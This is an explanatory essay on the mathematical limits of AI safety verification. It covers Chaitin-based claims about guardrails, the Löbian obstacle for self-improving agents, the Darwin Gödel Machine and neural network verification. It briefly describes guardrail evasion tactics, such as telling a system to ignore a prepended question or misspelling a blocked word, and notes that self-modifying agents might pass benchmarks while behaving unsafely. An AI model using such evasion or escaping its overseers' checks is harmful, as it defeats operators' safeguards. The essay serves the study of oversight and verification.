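Chaitin showed that a system with n bits of axioms can't prove that any particular string has complexity above n + c, where c does not depend on the axioms. Raatikainen (1998) argues in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* that this limit doesn't measure a proof system's power, because the highest complexity a system can prove depends on how one numbers the programs. If complexity means the number of the first program that outputs a string, a contrived but legitimate numbering makes the limit zero for ZFC, and therefore for every weaker theory.

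### From complex strings to malicious prompts

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, applied Chaitin's argument to guardrails in a December 2025 preprint. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published his article in May 2026.

In the preprint, Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers an AI system whose operator has a policy about which prompts to block. Let Γ be the set of prompts that the policy blocks. If prompts can be arbitrarily long, Γ is infinite, because one can lengthen a blocked prompt by putting a harmless question about the weather in front of it and telling the system to ignore the question. A checker C(T, p) returns 1 if T is a true statement and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify. The theorem is that for every checker there is a true statement T with

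> C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

From this Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system output forbidden information.

Whether that follows depends on the content of T. Before stating the theorem, Vassilev gives "x is an adversarial prompt that the policy deems unacceptable" as an example. A guardrail that could not confirm this statement might well let x through. But the proof uses a different statement, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a blocked prompt. It then follows Chaitin's argument, in which a short program searches for a blocked prompt and a proof that only longer programs can output it. If the search succeeded, the short program would output the prompt, contradicting the proof.

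The theorem therefore establishes that a checker can't prove certain blocked prompts to be complex, not that a guardrail fails to block them. In fact, Vassilev's proof assumes that a program can list everything the policy forbids, because the search program goes through the prompts in Γ one after another. Searching through all strings instead removes this assumption, but then the policy has no role in the search, and the result is Chaitin's original theorem.

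Vassilev also concludes more generally that there are truths no AI system will ever be able to prove. This is correct for a fixed, sound proof system and strings of unlimited length. It applies equally to people who rely on a fixed proof system, and Vassilev describes AI's limits as similar to those of humans.

### A policy that bans one word

Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that contains the word "anthrax" and allows all others. A filter can enforce it by scanning each prompt for those seven letters in a row, and the scan always finishes with the right answer.

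Vassilev's theorem still applies, because infinitely many prompts contain the word "anthrax". One is "anthrax" followed by the results of two billion coin tosses. Its complexity is almost certainly greater than a billion, but the million-bit checker in the example above can't prove that. The filter doesn't need that proof to block the prompt, which it does after reading the first seven letters.

No prompt evades this policy, although people can easily defeat its purpose by misspelling the word or describing the disease without naming it. The gap between a written rule and its purpose is a serious problem for real guardrails, but the theorem doesn't address it, because the theorem is about prompts that the policy already blocks.

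NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". A single rule that blocks every prompt is a counterexample. That rule would make the system useless, but the proof doesn't require guardrails to let useful prompts through.

Vassilev regards the result as stronger than earlier ones because it assumes only that AI systems compute, while the others needed assumptions about, for example, the distribution of adversarial prompts. But because the theorem is so general, it can't explain why real guardrails fail. It applies equally to a word filter that never makes a mistake and to one that misses half the prompts it should block.

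Some policies are impossible for any filter to enforce exactly. For example, to block exactly the prompts that contain a program that would delete a log, a filter would have to decide whether any given program deletes the log, which is impossible. A filter could still block every prompt that contains code, but it would also refuse many harmless requests.

### Prompts of limited length

Real AI systems accept only a limited amount of text at once, known as the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev's second version of the theorem covers this case. It states that for every checker there is still a true statement that the checker can't prove.

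Suppose the window holds W bits. A window of one million tokens, at about four characters per token and eight bits per character, holds about 32 million bits. Any prompt that fits has a program of at most W + c bits that prints it, so once n reaches W + c, the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n" is false for every prompt. But Chaitin's contradiction arises only if n is greater than the length of the search program, which contains the checker, so the argument works only for checkers that are, roughly, shorter than the window. The million-bit checker is short enough, so it can't prove that any prompt has complexity much above a million bits, although most prompts that fill the window have complexity close to 32 million.

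The theorem fails for some longer checkers. Each of the finitely many prompts has a definite complexity, so a checker containing a table of these values could prove every true statement of this kind. Chaitin showed that much less than a full table is enough. A single axiom of about n bits can give the number of programs of up to n bits that eventually stop. The checker can then run all of these programs until that many have stopped. The rest never will, so it can read off the complexity of every string up to n. This would take an extremely long time, but Vassilev's theorem sets no time limit.

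The proof also contains a smaller mistake. Vassilev considers separately the case in which programs of up to n bits can output every blocked prompt. The statement about length is then false for every such prompt, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker doesn't prove it. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't prove, and a checker isn't supposed to prove false statements anyway.

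A table could enforce the policy too, by listing every possible prompt with the verdict "allow" or "block". It would have about a million entries for prompts of 20 bits, but 2^32,000,000 for prompts of 32 million bits, which is far too many to store, and somebody would have to decide each verdict. Vassilev similarly argues that no organization has the resources to test every prompt that fits in a real context window. This is a serious practical obstacle, but it comes from the number of prompts, not from incompleteness.

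Kolmogorov complexity does set one limit on small guardrails. Suppose the shortest program that prints the whole table of verdicts is k bits long. A guardrail much shorter than k bits must then give the wrong verdict on some prompt, because otherwise a program shorter than k bits could print the table by running the guardrail on every prompt. But the wrong verdict might be to block something harmless. Nobody knows how large k would be for a policy that matched people's judgments about harm.

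### Monitoring and updating

NIST presented the proof as support for moving from a "one and done" approach to security toward continuous monitoring and updating. Vassilev recommends that red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, keep searching for new adversarial prompts, and that developers keep updating the guardrails to block them. Operators should also prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have.

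This is sensible advice, and some of the evidence for it doesn't depend on the theorem. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents had a near-perfect success rate. NIST adds that human language offers practically unlimited ways to hide a harmful intention, so people who write a fixed set of rules are unlikely to anticipate them all. Planning for failures makes sense as long as nobody knows how to build perfect guardrails, even if they are possible in principle.

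The theorem gives no reason to prefer updating the rules to leaving them unchanged. A finite set of rules is still finite after developers add another, so the theorem applies equally to the new set. Vassilev argues that updates make attacks harder because prompts that worked against the old policy may not work against the new one. That is plausible, but only experiments can show how much harder attacks become, because the proof doesn't cover how many prompts get through or how long it takes to find one.

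Some of the publicity left out these distinctions. NIST claimed in its statement that, whatever rules an AI system has, some prompt can make the system ignore them. The next day, the trade publication Help Net Security turned the claim into a headline, *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

### A proof with every output

Vassilev's preprint inspired a similar argument about the outputs of AI systems. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (April 2026), Hasan considered instances x that each consist of an input z, an output y and a policy Π. P(x) means that y satisfies Π on input z. For a self-driving car, z could describe the surroundings, y could be a control action, and Π could require a minimum stopping distance.

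Hasan assumes that compliant instances are common. More precisely, there is a constant d such that, for infinitely many lengths m, at least 2^(m−d) of the 2^m strings of length m comply. Fewer than 2^(m−d) strings have complexity below m − d, so at least one compliant string of each such length is at least that complex. Hasan then proves that, for large enough n, a sound proof system can't prove any statement of the form

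> P(x) and K(x) > n.

This is correct, and the proof is again Chaitin's. But Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant instances above any given complexity, which drops the second half of the statement, K(x) > n. That half is the unprovable part, and a system that can't prove "A and B" may still be able to prove A.

Suppose the policy limits a car's speed to 30 kilometers per hour, the input includes two billion bits of random camera noise, and the car chooses a speed of 20. The instance is almost certainly too complex for the proof system to prove that it is complex. But the proof system can prove that the instance complies by comparing 20 with 30, and it can certify every other compliant instance of this policy in the same way. The policy meets Hasan's assumption, so the conclusion is false for this policy.

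The conclusion is false for any policy that a program can check in finite time for each input and output, because the record of a successful check is a proof of compliance. It can be true of other policies. For example, if the output is a program that must never delete a log, every sound proof system cannot prove that some compliant outputs comply. The reason is undecidability, though, and these outputs need not be complex. If ZFC is consistent, one output it cannot prove compliant is the 215-state machine, altered to delete the log where it would have halted.

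Hasan recommends that an AI attach to each output a proof that the output complies, so that the verifier only has to check the proof. This can't get around the theorem, because Hasan defines verification as the existence of a proof in a fixed proof system. If that system has no proof that an output complies, the AI can't attach one. The AI could offer a proof in a stronger system, but then the overseer would have to trust the stronger system's axioms.

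Attached proofs can spare the verifier from having to search for a proof, as in Necula's scheme for untrusted programs. Hasan suggests using succinct cryptographic proofs, which a verifier can check efficiently. In one proposed application, several suppliers combine data from their sensors, and each could attach a proof that its contribution obeys shared safety rules.

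## An AI that must prove its successor safe

An AI that improves itself has to judge its successors, which makes it an overseer too. If it requires proof that a successor is safe, it faces a limit from Löb's theorem, which restricts what a proof system can establish about its own proofs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, worked on this problem from about 2013.

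### An agent that acts only on proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). Their agent takes an action only if its theory T proves that the action is safe, which here means that it either achieves the agent's goal or has no important effect. Suppose that one available action is to build a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The agent must first prove that whatever the successor does will be safe. The natural argument has four lines:

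1. The successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. (The agent can establish this by reading the successor's code.)
2. So if the successor takes action x, T proves "x is safe".
3. If T proves "x is safe", then x is safe.
4. So every action the successor takes is safe.

People who trust T would accept this argument. But the agent can use it only if the whole argument is a proof in T, and line 3 is a general claim that certain theorems of T are true.

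If the agent knew which action the successor would take and had the proof, it could check it and would not need line 3. But it would then have to work out the successor's decisions in advance. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares argue, in a report whose abstract appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that this defeats the purpose of building a smarter successor, because an agent that could predict the successor in detail would already be as smart. They use the term "Vingean reflection" for reliable reasoning about successors that the agent can't predict in detail.

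### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that line 3 is unavailable. His theorem applies to any theory T that contains enough arithmetic and whose proofs a program can check. For any statement P, if T proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T proves P.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if T proves P, then P is true".
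2. Let T′ be T with the extra axiom "P is false". By line 1, T′ proves that T does not prove P.
3. Adding "P is false" to T produces a contradiction only if T proves P. This fact is simple enough to prove in T′, so T′ proves that T′ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, T′ is inconsistent.
5. So "P is false" contradicts the axioms of T, which means that T proves P.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defines one proof system as trusting another about a statement when the first can prove that, if the second proves the statement, the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can trust itself only about statements it already proves.

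Let P be "deleting the log is safe". If T proves line 3 for this action, then T proves that deleting the log is safe. The same holds for every other action, so the agent would approve all of them. Limiting line 3 to claims about safety therefore doesn't help. If T proved the corresponding line for all statements, it would prove all statements, including 0 = 1.

If T is sound, the agent can't prove line 3 in general, so it can't use the argument to approve its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem about self-modification shows that no algorithm can handle every program, but the Löbian obstacle arises even for a single successor that is obviously as safe as its parent.

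### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examine an agent with a default action, such as doing nothing, and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggested action a must come with a proof in T that

> EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, d),

where o is the agent's observation, d is the default action and EU is expected utility. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the check fails. As in Necula's scheme for untrusted programs, nobody has to trust the component that supplies the proofs.

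The agent can approve a successor with the same design if T proves that the successor's default is at least as good as the agent's own and that the theorems of the successor's theory are true. The second condition fails if the agent and the successor both use T.

Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the difficulty with an example that hardly depends on formal logic. An agent wants somebody to press a button and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and waiting leaves it in the same situation. If it trusts its own future reasoning, it can argue that at the next step it will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can wait. It repeats this argument at every step and never presses the button.

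This is the procrastination paradox. The goal is a liveness property, so no finite delay counts as a failure. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove line 3, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button. A repair that gives agents more trust in their successors must not bring the paradox back. Fallenstein found nearly the same failure in a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues that uses probabilities instead of proofs.

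### Successors with weaker theories

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can prove line 3 for a successor that uses T₆, which can do the same for a successor that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses plain ZFC and can no longer use this argument to justify another rewrite.

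Starting at a higher level only delays the point at which the agent runs out of levels. Logicians can extend the sequence past all the finite levels using infinite numbers called ordinals, but this doesn't remove the limit, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Fallenstein and Soares find this solution unsatisfactory, but the practical loss may be small. Every theory in the sequence includes ZFC, so even the last successor can prove nearly all of ordinary mathematics, and an agent that started at level one billion could rewrite itself a billion times. A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) also suggested that agents could reach any finite depth by repeatedly adding such axioms. The axioms do add to the assumptions that must be trusted. Set theorists can prove all the theories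 Tₙ consistent if they assume a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite set too large to reach from smaller sets by the usual operations.

### Theories that never run out

Another idea is an endless sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each theory has axioms that the next one's theorems are true. The plain version is inconsistent. Raising every index in a proof by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, so T₀ can prove that T₁ proves everything T₀ does. Since T₀ also proves that the theorems of T₁ are true, it proves that its own theorems are true, and by Löb's theorem it then proves every statement.

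Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this argument with an extra condition. In their version, the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true unless the number n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. A program can check this for any particular n, so if ZFC is consistent, each agent can trust the next. But if the theories start from something weaker than ZFC, such as Peano arithmetic, they can't prove that the condition holds for every n, and the index-raising argument requires that proof. An awkward side effect is that T₀ proves that ZFC is inconsistent, which is presumably false. These agents also put off pressing the button forever, according to *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a MIRI workshop.

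Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of theories in which each theory proves only true statements and proves that the next one is consistent. If a theory is consistent, its proofs of safety properties are reliable, but its proofs of liveness properties may not be. An agent can therefore rely on its successor's proof that, for example, the AI never destroys the world. Fallenstein and Soares extend this to comparisons of expected utility in which later rewards count for less, because these comparisons can be restated as claims about every finite stretch of time.

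These agents have to switch to a new theory in every generation. *Vingean Reflection* points out that an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself whenever it examined its own code, even if the code needed no improvement.

### Counting down an unknown number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "parametric polymorphism" lets every generation keep the same theory. They add to T a symbol k, which stands for an unspecified whole number. Only one new kind of axiom constrains k: if k is greater than 0 and T proves a statement, then the statement is true with k − 1 in place of k.

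Suppose a successor acts only on proofs that its actions are safe for the next k steps. If k is greater than 0, its parent can conclude that those actions are safe for k − 1 steps. Handing over to the successor takes one step, so the parent has shown safety for k steps, as its own rule requires. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor.

The new axioms don't cause a contradiction. If k is 0, they require nothing. If all the axioms hold when k is n, then everything T proves also holds for n, so the new axioms hold when k is n + 1. By induction, the axioms hold for every whole number k. People outside the system can therefore conclude that the agent is safe for any number of steps, although the agent can conclude only that it is safe for k steps.

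This also prevents the agent from procrastinating forever. If the agent must ensure that somebody presses the button within k steps, it can't rule out that k is 0, so it can't leave the pressing to a successor.

However, an agent of this kind trusts its copies only about the future. *Vingean Reflection* gives the example of an agent facing a hard decision that an exact copy has already worked out. The agent can prove that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, but it still can't adopt the copy's decision without redoing the work. One commenter argued that this caution is right, because otherwise somebody could tell the agent that it was about to take some arbitrary action, and it would infer that the action was safe.

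Most of the proposed agents can't trust their own notes either. If an agent runs out of memory, writes "I have proved P" in a notebook and reads it later, it can conclude that a proof of P exists, but it has to find the proof again to conclude that P is true.

### A self-replacing operating system

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implemented a form of this method in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. They used the logic ("outer HOL") to reason about a formal copy of itself ("inner HOL"). On the assumption that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, their software can prove, for a wide range of statements, that the statement is true if inner HOL proves it. The proof in inner HOL can't use the same assumption, because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

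Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. If every update had to leave the proof checker and the replacement mechanism unchanged, people would need to verify those parts only once. But Fallenstein and Kumar also wanted to allow updates that change the replacement mechanism.

Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it permits, behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) be the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the last. Before installing v, the current system demands a proof in inner HOL of

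> for every t, if C(t) then Safe(t, v).

Outer HOL can derive from the existence of such a proof that, for every t, C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v). The current system is safe for t + 1 updates if it behaves safely itself and every version it might install is safe for t updates. So C(t + 1) implies that the current system is safe for t + 1 updates, which has the same form as the original requirement. Assuming one more cardinal lets the proof cover one more update, and later versions can repeat the argument.

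The people who verify the first version still have to assume that C(t) holds for every t. That assumption follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of infinite set that set theorists often study.

An outside expert who reviewed the paper for Open Philanthropy knew of no earlier system that supported such reasoning to any depth in a general-purpose proof assistant. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not built a self-updating program, and apparently had no proof checker that could run inside HOL. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the work revealed difficulties that were not obvious from the theory, and the next step was to build toy agents.

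A theorem prover called Milawa lets users replace its entire proof checker if they prove that the old checker could already prove everything the new one can. This avoids the obstacle because users don't have to prove that those theorems are true. The new checker can be faster, but it can't prove anything new.

### Changing the logic

Some researchers have tried to remove Löb's theorem altogether. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes a logic of belief in which the theorem isn't derivable. Its agents never believe contradictions, but they don't always know what they know. The paper recommends the logic as a model of humanlike agents with imperfect information. The logic doesn't help an agent that relies on a theory such as ZFC, because such a theory can verify any finished proof, so whenever it proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable.

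Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) adds a notion of "assertibility" to arithmetic, which resolves some paradoxes about agents that need permission for a particular action. Delegation is harder because the first agent must affirm in advance every judgment the second might make. Weaver notes that a self-modifying machine might need limits on which parts of its code it can rewrite.

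### Trust with probabilities

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant and colleagues replaced proof with probability. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. By definition, if these probabilities are treated as market prices, no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

A logical inductor's current probability for a statement roughly equals the average of the probabilities it expects to assign later. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains that this property alone doesn't amount to trust in its later beliefs. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 50% could expect to become certain of the wrong answer, whether the statement is true or false, and the average would still be 50%.

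Garrabrant and colleagues proved a stronger result. If we condition on a logical inductor later assigning a statement a probability above 95%, its current probability for the statement is at least 95%, up to an error that shrinks toward zero over time. This holds even if its current probability without that condition is low.

Self-reference still limits how precisely a logical inductor can trust its future beliefs. An example is the sentence "my future self will give this sentence a probability below 0.5". If the future probability is exactly 0.5, the sentence is false, so the logical inductor assigns it a probability close to 0 under that condition. If the condition is only that the future probability will be extremely close to 0.5, it assigns a probability of about 0.5. This limited precision keeps the paradox from producing a contradiction.

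The result gives an overseer less assurance than a certificate would. It doesn't establish how long the error will take to become small, and it covers only the later beliefs of the same procedure, whereas a successor might work quite differently.

Two other Open Philanthropy reviewers doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. One expected that it wouldn't affect probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. The other expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners that use logic only when it helps. Fallenstein and Soares accept that basing an agent's behavior entirely on formal proofs is unrealistic, but they think a self-improving AI would probably use formal logic when it needed very high confidence in a successor's code. So far, self-improving systems have developed much as the reviewers expected.

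### From the Gödel machine to benchmark tests

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, the best-known design for a self-improving AI that relies on proof. As Bill Hibbard describes it in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), one part of the program chooses actions by any ordinary method while another searches for a proof that switching to a particular new program would be an improvement. If the search succeeds, the new program replaces the old one.

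Fallenstein and Soares show that the Löbian obstacle applies here too, since a Gödel machine can't prove that another one with the same theory is consistent. The machine must also prove that switching to a new program is better than carrying on as it is. If its theory were inconsistent, then by carrying on it might, by luck, "prove" that the best possible program was an improvement and switch to that. It can't rule this out, so it can't prove that any particular switch is better.

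Hibbard objects that proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities for what the agent will observe, so they are no more reliable than statistical calculations.

The *Darwin Gödel Machine* gives up proof and tests each change instead. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues start with a coding agent, a language model with software tools that let it edit and run code. The system then repeats a cycle:

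1. It selects one or more parent agents from an archive.
2. Each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
4. If it still works as a coding agent, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

Keeping an archive lets the search return to an agent that looked unpromising but may have better descendants. During the experiment, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages.

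These are large improvements, and no agent had to prove anything about its successor. But the scores measure only programming ability on the chosen tasks. An agent that solved more of them but deleted a log in some untested situation would still join the archive. The procedures for choosing parents and maintaining the archive were also fixed, so the agents could not rewrite the part of the system that evaluated them.

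Later systems have changed how agents are selected and how much they can rewrite. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of all of an agent's descendants to guide the search. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share their experience. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a system called Hyperagents lets agents edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, which improved performance in several fields.

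In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Nada Amin argues that programs should be able to modify themselves if each modification comes with a proof, and that progress in verification and language models makes this worth trying again.

### An overseer with a stronger theory

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own theorems, but an outside overseer can use a stronger theory. Suppose an AI acts only on proofs in Peano arithmetic and the overseer uses ZFC. ZFC proves that the theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, so the overseer can accept line 3 and the rest of the argument. By induction, the conclusion covers every later generation that keeps the same theory and rule, so ZFC is enough for all of them.

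The AI would still be unable to prove its successor safe, so under its own rule it would not build one. The overseer could instead approve each successor, or give the AI a second rule that permits any successor that keeps the proof checker and both rules unchanged. Before adding the second rule, the overseer would prove in ZFC that permitting such successors is safe.

The overseer's theory doesn't have to be much stronger than the AI's. ZFC has infinitely many axioms. For any fixed, finite set of them, ZFC can prove that if a given statement follows from that set, the statement is true. An overseer that uses ZFC could therefore judge an AI that uses only the first million axioms of ZFC, and the AI would seldom need more.

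An overseer with exactly the same theory as the AI can still check each proof as it arrives, which doesn't require line 3. The obstacle arises only when the overseer wants to approve actions in advance, without seeing their proofs.

The overseer loses its advantage if the AI adopts a theory at least as strong as the overseer's, for example by adding a large-cardinal axiom to ZFC. The overseer can't prove that all the theorems of such a theory are true, so it would have to either accept the new axiom on other grounds or refuse the change. It also can't base its confidence in its own theory on a proof in that theory. Confidence in ZFC rests largely on about a century of use in which nobody has found a contradiction.

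## Proofs about trained neural networks

The impossibility theorems do not rule out proofs about particular systems, and researchers have produced many such proofs about trained neural networks. Most of these networks have no loops and always give an answer, so the main difficulty is the number of possible inputs.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn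 to either side), and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the five inputs vary continuously, so simulations cannot cover every encounter. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved statements about all encounters of a given kind in *Reluplex*.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer plus a constant, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The unit is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Once we fix which units are active, the network is a linear function, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear inequalities, can determine whether any input breaks a requirement. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of states, which is too many to check one by one.

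Reluplex, short for "ReLU with simplex", avoids most of these combinations. It searches for an input that breaks the requirement, temporarily letting some units have outputs that don't match their inputs. It then repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit active and one with it inactive, only after repairing the same unit five times. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough to work out the states of all the others. If every case ends in a contradiction, no input breaks the requirement.

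Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements, some of them on many networks. These are seven of them:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unsettled | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
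| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | All proved | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | Unsettled | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |

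The developers decided that the second requirement, which 35 networks failed, was wrong. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away, and the developers considered this acceptable. The last refutation exposed a real difference between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

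Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to an input could change the advisory. A network is δ-locally robust at an input x if it gives the same answer for every input whose numbers each differ from those of x by at most δ. For one input, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a different advisory within δ = 0.05 and ten minutes to prove that there was none within δ = 0.025. For another, it took six seconds to prove robustness for δ = 0.01 but four hours for δ = 0.1.

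### Why the worst cases are hard

Katz and colleagues prove that determining whether some input breaks a requirement of this kind is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. Here the certificate is an input that breaks the requirement, which a program can check by running the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP and, like PSPACE-hard problems, probably have no polynomial-time algorithm.

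The proof translates logic puzzles into networks. In the problem 3-SAT, one has to choose "true" or "false" for each of several variables so that every clause on a list holds. A clause combines three variables or their negations, as in "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute the truth of this clause as

> 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

This is 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if all three are false. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. The total can equal n if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

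A network's inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which the translation has to exclude. Katz and colleagues try to do this by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, where ε is a small number, but this holds for every x from 0 to 1, so it excludes none of the values in between. If every variable is ½, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true and even an unsolvable puzzle passes. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0 repairs the proof, because 0 and 1 are the only values from 0 to 1 that satisfy it.

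The theorem itself is correct. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) shows that the problem is this hard even for networks with a single layer. Because inputs are real numbers, one also has to show that some offending input can be written with reasonably few digits. An earlier argument left out this bound, and an expanded version of the paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves it.

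When a network violates the requirement, there is always a short proof, namely an input that breaks it, but a proof that no such input exists may be extremely long. NP-completeness describes the worst cases, though, and the ACAS Xu networks turned out to be much easier to verify than those.

### Interval bounds

Later verifiers handle many cases at once by calculating with ranges, as the Linux verifier does. The simplest such method, interval bounds, starts with a range for each input and works through the network layer by layer, calculating a range of possible values for each unit. This takes only a few times as long as running the network once.

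The ranges can be much too wide. Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1, and its output is

> ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The output is always 0. But interval bounds give [0, 1] for each term, so the computed range of the difference runs from 0 − 1 to 1 − 0, or [−1, 1]. This is a valid overapproximation, but the calculation does not account for both terms depending on the same x.

Suppose the overseer requires the output to stay within 0.5 of zero. The bound [−1, 1] is too wide to prove this, but the verifier can split the input range in half. For x between 0 and 0.5, both terms lie in [0, 0.5], so their difference lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. For x between 0.5 and 1, both terms lie in [0.5, 1], so their difference again lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and the requirement holds for every x between 0 and 1.

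With k equal pieces, the bound is 1/k. It therefore takes 1,000 pieces to prove that the output stays within 0.001 of zero, and no finite number of pieces proves that the output is exactly zero. The number of pieces also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Cutting each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten gives 100,000 boxes. A small color image has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each in half gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

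The width of the ranges depends on how the network computes its function. A network whose weights are all zero also outputs 0 for every x, and interval bounds are exact for it. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) discusses a more general result, that networks suited to interval bounds can approximate the same functions as networks in general. The construction probably needs exponentially large networks, so it offers little help with an already trained network.

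### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Tighter methods keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Suppose the input z of a ReLU lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Two straight lines then enclose the ReLU:

> αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. By substituting such lines layer by layer, the verifier obtains bounds on the output that are linear in the network's inputs. It is easy to find the highest and lowest values of a linear function on a box.

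If x ranges from −1 to 1 in the earlier example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), interval bounds still give [−1, 1]. With linear bounds, the first ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and the second is at least αx, so the output is at most (x + 1)/2 − αx. This upper bound reaches 1 when α is 0, but it is ½ for every x when α is ½. The same argument works for the lower bound, so the output lies in [−½, ½].

No other choice of lines does better. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of ReLU between −1 and 1 is a triangle, which allows any value from 0 to ½ at x = 0. A verifier that considers each unit separately therefore can't rule out that the first term is ½ while the second is 0. Every method that encloses each unit in its own convex region has this limitation, which researchers call the convex relaxation barrier. In a deep network, the errors from many units can add up until the final bound is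 useless.

One way past the barrier is to split on the state of a unit. If x is at least 0, both terms equal x. If x is at most 0, both terms are 0. Their difference is 0 either way, so two cases are enough to prove that the output is always exactly 0, which interval bounds couldn't do with any number of pieces.

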